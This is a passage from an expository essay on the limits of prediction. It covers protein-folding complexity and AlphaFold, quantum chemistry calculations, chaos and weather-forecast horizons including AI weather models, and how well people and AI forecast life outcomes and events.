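Computer scientists have proved that predicting a protein's folded shape is NP-hard in simplified models. In one model, each amino acid either repels water or doesn't, the chain lies on a grid, and the best shape brings together as many water-repelling amino acids as possible. Two groups proved the result for this model in 1998, one on a flat grid and the other in three dimensions. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes a passage in which Naam lists "some important scenarios of protein folding" among exponentially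 difficult problems.

Naam wrote that in 2014. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 entered CASP, a contest in which teams predict protein structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published. Its median score was about 92 out of 100, and a score above 90 indicates accuracy roughly comparable to that of experiments.

The NP-hardness proofs for protein folding cover every possible sequence, including ones that no organism has ever made, so AlphaFold did not refute them. Evolution tends to remove proteins that cannot fold reliably, because organisms need working proteins. Natural proteins also do not always take their most stable shape. Serpins, a family of proteins found in blood, do their job in a shape less stable than another they can take.

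A network can also learn from the record evolution left, because the same protein usually exists in many species with slightly different sequences. If the amino acid at position 75 gets smaller whenever the one at position 20 gets larger, the two probably touch in the folded protein, and a change in one makes room for a change in the other. A chain of 150 amino acids has only 11,175 pairs of positions, and even partial knowledge of which ones touch rules out nearly all of Levinthal's shapes.

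AlphaFold 2 combines such clues with patterns it learned from about 170,000 known structures, which took half a century of laboratory work to determine. It predicts the positions of the atoms without simulating how the chain folds. Its accuracy falls sharply when it finds fewer than about 30 related sequences.

Questions about proteins remain harder to answer when the database of known structures contains less relevant data. Roughly a third of the amino acids in human proteins lie in disordered regions, which have no fixed shape. The database contains little about these regions because the main laboratory methods work best on molecules with a stable shape. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, sometimes wrongly predicts an ordered structure for a disordered region.

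Predicting how proteins move is difficult for a similar reason. Many proteins work by switching between shapes, but a laboratory may have recorded only one. Microsoft's BioEmu, published in 2025, generates a range of possible shapes for a protein. It was trained partly on simulations of molecular motion, which are slow to run and imperfect.

The effects of mutations are also hard to predict from structure alone. Changing one amino acid can stop a protein from folding, but AlphaFold 2 often predicts almost the same shape as before, because the related sequences it uses still indicate that shape. Knowing a protein's shape is also not enough to predict how a drug that binds to it will affect a patient.

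### Quantum chemistry and materials

In chemistry, the Schrödinger equation has been known for a century, but solving it exactly is infeasible for all but the smallest systems. It describes electrons by a wavefunction, which assigns a number to every possible arrangement of all the electrons together. On a grid with ten points in each direction, one electron has 1,000 possible positions, and two electrons have a million possible arrangements. One unit of table salt, a sodium and a chlorine atom, has 28 electrons and therefore 10⁸⁴ arrangements, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Many of these are redundant because electrons are interchangeable, but about 10⁵⁴ remain even if one ignores the electrons' spin.

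Chemists avoid this space by working with the electron density, which is how much electric charge there is at each point. In 1964 Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved that a system's lowest energy depends only on this density. On the same grid, the density takes 1,000 numbers however many electrons there are. The hard part is then converting the density into energy, because nobody knows a practical exact formula. Norbert Schuch and Frank Verstraete showed in 2009 that an efficient general method for this conversion would also solve a class of problems at least as hard as NP.

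Density functional theory, the most widely used method in the field, therefore relies on approximate formulas. The simplest treats the electrons near each point as if they belonged to a uniform cloud. It often predicts the shape of a crystal well enough, but it can get the band gap wrong by a factor of two. The band gap is a range of energies that electrons in a material cannot have, and it determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell absorbs.

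In chemistry, more accurate methods take more computing time, which can become prohibitive without growing exponentially. Suppose a simple calculation for 100 electrons takes one minute, and its running time grows with the cube of the number of electrons. A more accurate one takes 100 minutes, and its time grows with the fourth power. For 1,000 electrons, the simple calculation would take about 17 hours and the more accurate one nearly two years.

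| Electrons | Simple method | More accurate method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 1.9 years |
| 10,000 | 1.9 years | 19,000 years |

Even the slower method is not exact. In tests published in 2006 by Mark van Schilfgaarde and two colleagues, one of the best versions was off by about 8% for diamond's band gap and about 11% for zinc oxide's. Later refinements have reduced such errors.

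Machine learning has made approximate calculations much faster. A network can learn to estimate a material's energy by adding up contributions from each atom and its surroundings, so ten times as many atoms take about ten times as much computation. In 2025, Meta and its partners released more than 100 million density functional calculations for training such networks. The calculations took about six billion processor hours, but a trained network can estimate the result of a new calculation thousands of times faster than running it.

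A network trained to imitate density functional theory reproduces its errors. Microsoft's Skala, also from 2025, is an attempt to improve the theory itself. It learned a better formula from highly accurate calculations on small molecules, and predicted the energy needed to pull such molecules apart to within about one kilocalorie per mole. Good training data takes a lot of computation to produce, because the standard method takes about 128 times as long when a molecule doubles in size. Materials in which many electrons strongly influence one another are even harder to model, and are one of the main reasons for interest in quantum computers.

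Small errors in a reaction's calculated energy barrier can cause large errors in its predicted speed. At room temperature, an error of one kilocalorie per mole changes the predicted speed about fivefold, and an error of three changes it nearly 160-fold.

This is a reason to doubt that even a very capable AI could design new materials or molecular machines entirely by calculation. A plan with several steps that each rely on an approximation can fail at any of them. Even an exact solution of the equation would not be enough, because it would describe an ideal crystal, while a real piece of silicon contains impurities that someone has to measure.

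The argument shows that experiments remain necessary, but not how many are needed. Calculations are already useful for screening. If one quick calculation eliminates 90% of 10,000 candidate materials and a slower one eliminates 90% of the rest, a laboratory needs to make only 100. The calculations need only be accurate enough to keep the best candidates on the list. Better approximations could reduce that number further, and nobody has proved a limit on accuracy that would prevent this for the materials people want.

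Checking the remaining candidates can also be difficult. In 2023 a robotic laboratory in Berkeley reported making 41 new compounds in 17 days, guided by such calculations. Other chemists argued that many were probably known materials in which different atoms share the same sites at random. The calculations were based on structures in which every atom had a fixed place.

### What made the difference

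The size of the search space did not reliably predict which problems AI would solve first. Shogi, or Japanese chess, has a larger game tree than chess, but AlphaZero overtook the leading shogi program in under two hours of training and needed four hours to overtake the chess program Stockfish. Go has a far larger tree than either, and AlphaZero took eight hours to pass the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. These opponents were not equally strong, so the times are only roughly comparable.

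The supply of examples mattered more. The rules of a board game are a perfect simulator, so AlphaZero could play 44 million games of chess against itself. At an hour each, those games would have taken a person about 5,000 years. Biologists had no comparable simulator for proteins, but they had known structures and related sequences. Chemists can generate accurate data with little computation only for small molecules.

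Fast feedback lets a solver make more attempts. A chess program gets the result as soon as a game ends, while a battery designer may wait years to see how a new material ages. Feedback in medicine is even slower. *The Structure of Opacity* estimates that only about 600 of 11,000 known human diseases have an approved treatment, partly because a drug's effect depends on the whole body and researchers have to observe it over time.

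Approximate answers were also good enough in the successful cases. A slightly inferior chess move usually does not lose the game, and a protein model can be useful with some atoms slightly out of place. When a small error ruins the result, as with a cipher key, the size of the search space is a much better guide to difficulty. Approximate answers can also fail against an opponent who looks for errors. KataGo evaluates most positions extremely well, but an attacker needs to find only one kind of position that it misjudges.

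## Chaos and the limits of forecasting

Forecasting, unlike chess, often involves no search, so better search methods cannot correct for small errors in the initial measurements. How far ahead a chaotic system can be forecast depends on how fast those errors grow.

### The forecast horizon

A system is deterministic if its present state completely determines its future. Chaos is deterministic behaviour in which tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially. If a measurement of the starting state is off by a small amount d₀, then after a time t the forecast is off by about

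d₀ × e^(λt)

where e is about 2.718. The number λ (the Greek letter lambda) is the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which small errors grow. If the user can tolerate an error of up to D, the forecast stays useful for a time

T = (1/λ) × ln(D/d₀)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose D is the error someone would make by simply quoting the system's long-run averages. Then T is the forecast horizon, after which the forecast is worth no more than those averages.

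Because d₀ is inside the logarithm, measuring ten times more precisely always adds the same amount of time to the forecast horizon, about 2.3/λ. A forecaster whose errors start at a thousandth of the tolerated size has to reduce them to a millionth to double the horizon, and to a trillionth to double it again. Similarly, if a solver needs 2ⁿ steps, the largest n it can handle grows only with the logarithm of the available computation.

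### Pinball

In a post for the research group AI Impacts, Jeffrey Heninger calculates the forecasting horizon for a simplified pinball table. Three round disks with a radius R of 2 centimetres stand in a triangle, with gaps L of 5 centimetres between them. The ball rolls without friction and loses no speed when it bounces. The player wants to keep it bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

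Suppose the ball's path is a small distance d to one side of where the player thinks it is. Because the disk is curved, the surface where the ball strikes is turned by an angle of at least d/R from what the player expects. The bounce doubles this angle. When the ball reaches the next disk, it is off by at least 2L/R × d, which is 5d. Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least five, so λ is at least ln 5, or about 1.6 per bounce.

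An error the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows by a factor of 5¹² over 12 bounces, to 2.4 centimetres. This is more than the radius of a disk, so the player cannot tell whether the ball will hit the next disk. An error of a thousandth of a millimetre grows to the same size in six or seven bounces. Measuring ten thousand times more precisely, down to the width of an atom, therefore lets the player predict only about six more bounces.

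Heninger concludes that even a superintelligence could not predict more than 12 bounces of a pinball, because quantum mechanics prevents anyone from locating the ball more precisely than an atom's width. This overstates the quantum limit. The uncertainty principle restricts position and momentum jointly, and a steel ball is heavy enough that both can be very precise. For an 80-gram ball rolling at a metre a second, the limit on position is nearer 10⁻¹⁷ metres, which would allow about 22 bounces. That is ten million times more precise than an atom's width but adds only ten bounces. Skilled players do better by keeping the ball away from the chaotic part of the table.

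### Guinn's calculation

Guinn used an even simpler system, which squares a number x, subtracts 1.9, and repeats. Starting from 0.5, this gives −1.65, 0.82, −1.22, −0.40, −1.74 and so on, without settling into a pattern. If x is off by a small amount d, its square is off by about 2x × d, so the error shrinks when x is between −½ and ½ and grows outside that range. The Lyapunov exponent is the long-run average of ln|2x|.

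*Limits of the Technological Singularity* treats x as a position in metres and each step as a second. With a starting error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, the forecast was wrong by more than 50% after 49 steps. With a millionth of that starting error, this took 74 steps. Making the starting error a million times smaller therefore added 25 steps, which implies that λ is about 0.55 and that errors grow by about 74% per step on average. Guinn takes the Planck length, 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres, as the smallest distance anyone could measure. Even with a starting error that small, the forecast would last only about 154 steps.

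Guinn presents the gain from 49 to 74 steps as a modest 50%, but that percentage depends on the initial precision. By the same formula, someone who could measure x only to the nearest centimetre could forecast about 16 steps, and a millionfold improvement would extend that to 41, which is also a gain of 25 steps. Whether the extra steps are useful depends on how long a step lasts and what the forecast is for.

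### Fast and slow chaos

Lyapunov exponents differ enormously between systems.

| System | Time for an error to grow tenfold | Time gained from a million times more precision |
|---|---|---|
| Heninger's pinball | 1.4 bounces | 8.6 bounces |
| Guinn's calculation | 4.2 steps | 25 steps |
| Weather, if errors always double every three days | 10 days | 60 days |
| Orbits of the inner planets | 11.5 million years | 69 million years |

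The last row uses a 1989 estimate by the astronomer Jacques Laskar, who found that errors in the orbits of the inner planets grow by a factor of e about every five million years. At that rate, an error of 15 metres in the Earth's position today grows to about 110 metres in ten million years, and to the distance from the Earth to the Sun in about 115 million years. The solar system is chaotic, but this doesn't matter for plans covering the next thousand years. Whether chaos limits a planner depends on how fast errors grow compared with how long the plan has to work.

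The weather row depends on an assumption that is probably false, namely that very small errors grow no faster than large ones.

### What stays predictable

Chaos destroys information about a system's exact state, but the system's typical behaviour often remains predictable. *The Structure of Opacity* describes a calculation by the physicist Michael Berry, which found that the gravitational pull of a single electron at the edge of the observable universe is enough to make the paths of molecules in a box of gas unpredictable after about 50 collisions. Yet an engineer can calculate the pressure of the gas very accurately, because pressure is an average over a huge number of molecules. Similarly, a forecaster can know that x in Guinn's calculation stays between −2 and 2 without measuring the starting value precisely.

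Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, point out that even the averages of chaotic systems can be unpredictable. Some chaotic systems can settle into several kinds of long-run behaviour, depending on how they start. In others, the averages drift unpredictably. Heninger and Johnson think a superintelligence might find patterns in such systems that people have missed, but could not recover the details that chaos has erased.

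Climate is the most familiar example of a predictable average. In *Climatic Predictability*, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz (1975) distinguished between forecasting which climate will come next and working out how the climate would respond to a given change, such as a doubling of carbon dioxide. Scientists can study that response without knowing the weather on any particular day. Slowly changing parts of the system also help with forecasts. Sea temperatures change more slowly than air temperatures, so they may favour a warm or wet season months ahead. Lorenz remarked that an excellent forecast for the next century would be that the next ice age will not have begun.

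Lorenz also considered the possibility that the climate might stay near one set of averages for a very long time and then switch to another without any outside cause, as some people had suggested for the ice ages. Even a long record would then be a poor guide to the averages that follow. AI faces a related problem with climate change. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, doubt that a network could learn from observations alone how the climate responds to conditions nobody has yet observed.

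How far ahead a forecast can go also depends on the current state of the system. Forecasters therefore run about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states (Palmer, 2024, *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*). The weather is in a predictable phase if the forecasts stay close together, but forecasters can still give probabilities if they spread out. Some relief agencies send supplies before they know whether a disaster will happen, as soon as its probability passes a threshold they set in advance.

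### Why weather may have an absolute limit

In Guinn's calculation, each extra digit of precision extends the forecast by the same amount of time, so with enough digits a forecast could reach any distance ahead. This may not be possible for the atmosphere, because it contains motions of many sizes. Errors in the position and strength of a large storm double about every three days, errors in the clouds within the storm double faster, and errors in the small eddies within the clouds double faster still.

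Palmer illustrates the consequence with a simple series. Suppose forecasters have perfect observations and a model that divides the atmosphere into boxes, and that its forecasts are useful for seven days. Halving the width of the boxes lets the model include smaller motions. If errors in those motions grow twice as fast, the improvement adds only 3.5 days. Halving the width again adds 1.75 days. However often forecasters repeat this, the total never exceeds

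7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days

Each halving takes at least eight times as much computation. Three halvings take at least 512 times as much and reach 13.1 days. All further improvements together would add less than a day.

Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, proposed that in some fluids, two nearly identical states become as different as two random ones within a fixed time, however small the initial difference. Using simplified equations for a flow the size of the Earth's atmosphere, Lorenz estimated that motions the size of a cumulus cloud are predictable for about an hour, ordinary weather systems for a few days and the largest patterns for a few weeks. The result holds only if small motions carry enough of the total energy.

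In 1972 Lorenz gave a talk on this work, asking whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. Many people associate the butterfly with his better-known 1963 model instead. That model has only three equations and no small eddies inside larger ones, and better measurements can extend its forecast horizon without limit. Palmer therefore calls the finite limit on forecasting the "real butterfly effect".

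Palmer wrote in 2024 that nobody knew whether the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid motion, have this property. In real air, friction smooths out eddies smaller than about a millimetre. Below that size ordinary chaos should return, and each extra digit of measurement precision would again lengthen the forecast by a constant amount. Errors at that scale grow so quickly, however, that the gain would probably be only a second or two per digit.

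### How firm the two-week estimate is

In 1975 Lorenz estimated how quickly small errors would spoil a forecast. Errors in the smallest motions reach their full size within a fraction of a day. After about a day they cause temperature errors of around one degree in the larger weather patterns, and those temperature errors then double every three days. At that rate, the forecast would be off by eight degrees after ten days. Growth slows as errors become large, so Lorenz put the absolute limit of forecasting at a few weeks.

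*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) traces the two-week limit on weather forecasts to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and others, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere. Estimates from better models are slightly longer. In one study, cutting today's measurement errors by 90% extended useful forecasts for the middle latitudes to about 15 days. In others, errors stopped growing after 17 days in the middle latitudes and after more than 20 days in the tropics.

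All these figures come from computer models, so their accuracy depends on how well the models represent small-scale motion. In simulations of two winter storms, Durran and Gingrich (2014) found that the largest errors were in the large-scale patterns from the start. They suggest that such errors may often limit forecasts more than tiny eddies do. If so, better measurements of the large patterns would still improve forecasts.

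Origo's *Vajon meddig jelezhető előre az időjárás?* (2026) reports a much longer estimate by researchers including Wei Zhang of the University of Miami, who put the ultimate limit at 129 days, give or take seven. They assumed perfect knowledge of the atmosphere, its physics and all future large-scale influences on it, so that the only uncertainty left was a quantum property of incoming sunlight. They then calculated how long that uncertainty would take to wipe out all information about the starting state. They expect forecasts in this ideal case to be as reliable after 62 days as today's are after five. But if small errors spread as fast as Lorenz calculated, even the uncertainty in sunlight would ruin a forecast long before day 129.

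In 2023 Heninger and Johnson wrote that weather simulations become worse than historical averages after about ten days. Forecasts can now do better, at least in some cases. *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* (2026) compared models on several extreme heat events and found that all but one of the models beat historical averages 10 to 15 days ahead. However, historical averages are especially poor forecasts of extreme heat, so they are easier to beat than usual.

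### Learning from 40 years of weather instead of 10³⁰

One way to forecast the weather without equations is to find a past day that looked like today and see what happened next. The old estimate that this method needs 10³⁰ years of records is so large because the match has to hold across the whole Northern Hemisphere. Suppose the hemisphere has 33 regions whose weather varies independently, and a random past day has a one in ten chance of matching today in each region. A match in all 33 would occur about once in 10³³ days, or 3 × 10³⁰ years.

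Developers train AI weather models on only about 40 years of records, yet the best of these models outperform physics-based ones on many measures up to ten days ahead. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons why the old estimate was so far off. A neural network learns a smooth rule for how one state leads to the next, so it does not need a past day that matches the whole hemisphere. It can also apply what it learned from a storm in one region to a similar storm elsewhere.

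*HealDA* (2026) suggests treating each area 1,000 kilometres square as a roughly independent example when training such a network. About 510 of these areas cover the Earth, so 40 years of daily maps provide more than seven million examples instead of 14,600. The atmosphere's effective dimension is also lower than its number of variables implies. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) describes this as the fundamental reason that learning from weather records works at all.

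The old estimate of how much data a forecaster needs was reasonable for the method it assumed, but a better method made it irrelevant. Learning from so few records does not by itself extend the two-week limit on how far ahead a forecast can reach.

### AI models without a butterfly effect

The AI models lack the butterfly effect. In 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig ran pairs of forecasts whose starting states differed by a thousandth of the usual measurement error. The differences grew very rapidly in a physics-based model but not in Huawei's AI model, Pangu-Weather. In *Can AI‐based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?* (2026), they tested more AI models, and none reproduced the effect in a physically consistent way. Some showed no sign of a limit on predictability, and others showed one only because of numerical noise.

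Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, examined four newer models that produce many possible forecasts from one starting state. In all four, errors gradually spread from small weather patterns to larger ones, as they should. But the models did not reproduce the fast initial growth of small errors well. The evidence for this is limited because the comparison covered only five days from a single date in June 2021. At a scale of about 400 kilometres, only one model, NeuralGCM, began with errors small enough to grow much.

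Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that the training data is the cause. Weather records leave out small eddies and most clouds, and many AI models learn to forecast in steps of 6 to 24 hours. The researchers tested this explanation with Lorenz 96, a simplified model of the atmosphere in which 8 slow variables represent large weather patterns and 256 fast ones represent small-scale motion. They trained 12 networks of identical design, some on only the slow variables and others on both kinds, with three different time steps.

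The network with the most complete data reproduced something like the butterfly effect, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of the network with the least complete data. A network given no data on the fast variables learned only their average effect on the slow ones, and errors in its slow variables grew about eight times more slowly than in the true system.

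The same thing happened with Pangu-Weather, which comes in four versions with different time steps. The version with 24-hour steps made useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The version with one-hour steps showed rapid, butterfly-like error growth, and its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. The number of steps may explain part of the difference, since a nine-day forecast takes 216 hourly steps instead of nine daily ones, which gives the network more chances to add errors of its own. But it cannot explain everything, because in Lorenz 96, networks given only the slow variables mostly lacked the butterfly effect even with the shortest time step.

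Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained networks to work backwards from current weather to earlier weather. One stayed accurate for 6.5 days into the past, while its forward-running counterpart stayed accurate for 9.1 days into the future. Physics-based models fail almost at once when run backwards, because processes that normally smooth out small differences amplify them instead. The network's success is further evidence that it had learned a smoother system than the real atmosphere.

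Leaving out small eddies helps a network because its calculations no longer magnify tiny errors. But the real atmosphere still has these eddies, and the weather will diverge from the forecast once their effects reach the larger patterns. The absence of the butterfly effect in a network is therefore not evidence that the atmosphere lacks it.

### Accurate hindcasts a month ahead

Vonich and Hakim asked how long GraphCast could stay close to the real weather if it began from the best possible starting state. For each of 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020, they ran a forecast, compared it with the actual weather, and calculated how to adjust the starting state to reduce the error. They repeated this many times, first for the opening two days and then for longer and longer periods.

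The adjustments were about as large as typical measurement errors. They reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the starting times, Vonich and Hakim extended the procedure to 32 days. These runs were about as accurate after 15 days as ordinary ones were after five. By the usual standard, they gave a useful picture of large-scale pressure patterns for 27.5 days, and they were still detectably better than ordinary runs at 33 days.

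These runs are hindcasts, made after the event. Finding the right starting state for a 32-day run requires a record of the weather on those 32 days, which a forecaster does not have. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge that they have no way to find such starting states in real time.

Chaos makes hindcasts easier in one respect. In Guinn's calculation, a rough record of 74 steps is enough to determine the starting value to about 10⁻¹⁶, because almost any other value would have produced a different record. Someone with that record could then "predict" all 74 steps correctly but would be no better at predicting the next 74.

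Vonich and Hakim thought their result still revealed something about the atmosphere, because if small errors limited forecasts to two weeks, no starting state should have kept the model close to the real weather for a month. But the adjustments might also have compensated for flaws in GraphCast. To check, they gave the adjusted starting states to Pangu-Weather. Its error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast, so much of the improvement was specific to GraphCast.

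In November 2026, Vonich and Hakim followed up with *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*. They left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast itself, again using the later weather. Over 36 start dates, this reduced the error across ten days by 76%, compared with 79% from adjusting only the starting state and 80% from adjusting both. A good fit to past weather therefore does not show whether the forecast error came from the starting state or the model.

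They then allowed a change to the starting state only if it improved both GraphCast's and Pangu-Weather's forecasts. Any other improvement had to come from adjusting GraphCast. Under this rule, the adjusted starting states alone reduced GraphCast's error by 31% instead of 79%, and Pangu-Weather's by 21% instead of 14%. This suggests that most of the original gain came from correcting GraphCast's flaws, although the two models may share flaws that the test cannot detect.

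Adjusting GraphCast separately for each day of the forecast reduced the error by 87%, but it also made it easier to fit chance features of a single period. Vonich and Hakim now doubt their earlier view that accurate month-long hindcasts are evidence of a longer natural limit on forecasting.

### Forecasts beyond two weeks

Some real forecasts reach beyond two weeks. In October 2026, researchers from MIT and Microsoft published an AI system that corrects the forecasts of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. According to 聯合新聞網's *氣象預報可在六週前 AI突破混沌理論極限*, the system doubled the accuracy of those forecasts two to six weeks ahead and was the first to consistently beat long-term averages over that range. Weather agencies in Kenya and elsewhere hope to use it for monsoon forecasts.

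The two-week limit applies to day-to-day weather, and Lorenz suggested in 1975 that slow influences such as sea temperatures could make average conditions predictable for longer. A useful six-week forecast therefore does not necessarily challenge 50 years of chaos theory, although *New weather model may finally offer a reliable six-week forecast* (Paul, 2026) presents it that way. A forecast can beat the long-term average by estimating the odds of a wet month slightly better, without predicting which days will be wet. Existing forecasts for this range were only slightly informative, so doubling their accuracy still leaves a lot of uncertainty.

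### When exact knowledge is not enough

Chaos limits prediction because nobody knows the starting state exactly. Even with an exact starting state, two other obstacles can remain. Sometimes there is no quicker way to learn an outcome than to work through every step that leads to it, which the physicist Stephen Wolfram named computational irreducibility. Some questions are also undecidable, meaning that no general procedure answers every case correctly.

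Some chaotic systems can be predicted without computing every step. One such system takes a number between 0 and 1, multiplies it by ten and drops the digit before the decimal point, so that 0.31415 becomes 0.1415. Repeating this is chaotic because each step multiplies any error by ten. Someone who knows the first 50 digits of the starting number can skip 40 of them and read off the first ten digits of the result of step 40. But no amount of computing power would let them predict the result of step 50, because it depends only on digits they don't know.

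Conversely, a calculation can lack a known shortcut even when we know its inputs exactly. In 1999 Ronald Rivest of MIT published a puzzle that involves squaring a number about 80 trillion times in a row, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed number of more than 600 digits. Using many computers does not help much, because each squaring needs the result of the one before. Rivest expected the puzzle to take 35 years, but faster hardware let the programmer Bernard Fabrot solve it in 2019 after about three and a half years of computing. Rivest could get the answer almost immediately because he knew the fixed number's two prime factors.

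Nobody has proved that there is no shortcut for people without those primes. *The Structure of Opacity* makes the same point about nature, where the claim that a particular system has no shortcut rests on experience rather than proof. Weather turned out to have a shortcut, as Chen and colleagues note that AI models can run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than physics-based ones. The range of forecasts has not grown nearly as much, because the starting measurements are still imprecise.

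Undecidability goes back to Alan Turing, who proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a program existed, someone could write a second program that uses it to predict whether the second program will stop, and then does the opposite. In 1990 the physicist Christopher Moore showed that physical motion can be undecidable in the same way. A single particle moving through a suitable arrangement of forces in three dimensions can carry out any computation, using the digits of its position as memory. Predicting whether the particle will ever reach a certain region can then be equivalent to predicting whether a program will ever stop, so no general method can do it, even when the particle's starting position is known exactly.

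This obstacle rarely matters for practical forecasts, because it applies to questions about whether something will ever happen. One can predict where the particle will be in an hour by calculating an hour of its motion. Many individual cases are also easy, such as a particle that circles forever in a simple orbit. Moore's particle can store unlimited information only if its position has unlimited digits. Heat and vibration would disturb a real particle, and chaos would soon amplify those disturbances enough to corrupt the computation.

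## Predicting and steering human affairs

In one respect people are harder to forecast than weather, because nobody has equations of motion for them. Forecasters have to learn from records of people's lives, sales and elections, which has so far worked only moderately well. But a planner who cannot foresee events may still be able to control them or profit from them.

### Predicting lives

The Fragile Families Challenge tested how well 160 teams of researchers could predict what would happen to particular families (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020, *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*). The teams all used the same data on 4,242 American families, each with a child born around 2000. The data included 12,942 variables from interviews, tests and home visits up to the child's ninth birthday. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15,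 including the child's school grades, whether the family had been evicted and whether the main carer had lost a job. They saw the outcomes for half of the families, and the organisers scored their predictions for others.

Salganik and colleagues scored entries by R², the share of the variation between families that the predictions account for. Predicting the average for every family scores 0, and perfect prediction scores 1. The best entries scored 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and between 0.03 and 0.06 for the other four outcomes. At 0.19, the typical error is only 10% smaller than it would be if every prediction were the average grade.

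Elaborate methods hardly improved on a simple model with four variables, which did nearly as well as the best entries and better than many of the rest. The model used the mother's ethnicity, marital status and education at the birth, plus a measure of the same outcome (or something close to it) at age nine. The entries' predictions were also closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. All the teams made poor predictions for the same families, mostly those whose outcomes were far from average, so another algorithm would probably have done the same. The result covers only six outcomes in one study, and other data might allow better predictions.

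### Predicting popularity

*Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (Martin, Hofman and colleagues, 2016) used far more data, 852 million tweets from 51 million Twitter users, to predict how many people would pass on a link. The best model reached an R² of 0.42, or 0.48 on tweets with complete information. Features of the content alone predicted little, with an R² below 0.05. A model that used only how often people had shared the user's earlier tweets did almost as well as one that used all the features.

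To find out how much of the remaining error was luck, the researchers built an artificial network of seven million users, where each message had a fixed chance of passing from one user to the next. They could start the same message from the same user a thousand times and see how much the results varied, which nobody can do on Twitter. When all messages were equally contagious, someone who knew everything about the starting conditions could predict how far a message would spread with an R² of about 0.93. When contagiousness varied by just 15% between messages, the highest possible R² fell to 0.60, even for someone who knew exactly how contagious each message was. This is probably because the few very contagious messages sometimes spread enormously and sometimes die out at once.

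The simulation is much simpler than a real social network, so 0.60 is only an illustration. The ceiling also applies only to predictions made before a message goes out. Predictions that use the first few hours of sharing are much better, and they help a marketer decide which messages to promote, though not how to write a popular one.

### AI against expert forecasters

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They think chess is a misleading comparison because machines win at it through speed, which matters in few other fields. They think skilled forecasters are already close to the limit of accuracy because most of the remaining error is unavoidable.

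AI has since caught up with those people. The forecasting site Metaculus regularly compares a team of its professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that the AI team trailed by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in summer 2026. The last gap is far too small to distinguish from chance, though individual professionals still took the top four places. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI won a separate Metaculus contest for the first time in September, and other AIs came second and fifth.

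Another comparison is with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. However, the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to adjust statistically for differences between the questions they answered and those the AI systems answered. The forecasting firm Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objects in *Not So Fast* that the comparison measures improving AI systems against a fixed human score.

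Market prices set a harder standard. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and forecasters see the current price. Dominus (2026) calculated that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by August had done worse than repeating that price. None had beaten it convincingly after correcting for the number of tests, since about 26 of 527 would pass the usual 5% threshold by luck.

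Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction holds so far, but the results would look the same if AI were passing the human level on its way up. If there is a ceiling, the scores should stop rising, and two seasons of near-equality are too few to show whether they have. Ordinary people were also far from any limit. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and others found that superforecasters could judge events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could judge events 60 days ahead.

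Small differences in score can also hide useful differences in judgement. Forecasts are often scored by the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, so lower scores are better. Suppose an event has a 70% chance, given everything anyone could know. A perfect forecaster says 70% and scores 0.21 on average, while one who says 60% scores 0.22. But if a market charges 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the event happens, the perfect forecaster can make an average profit of 17% by buying it.

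### Missing information

For *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families in the Fragile Families Challenge to learn why its predictions had failed. They deliberately included many children whose grades had been much better or worse than the best algorithm predicted.

Some of the causes came after the last survey. Bella, a cheerful child with two employed parents, began to struggle when her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed. Other causes could have been measured, but the surveys missed them. Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities, but an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school each morning, and her grades were far above the prediction. Some answers were also too coarse. Hennessey told an interviewer that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest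 option on the form, but the two fought physically, and her mother sometimes threw her out of the house.

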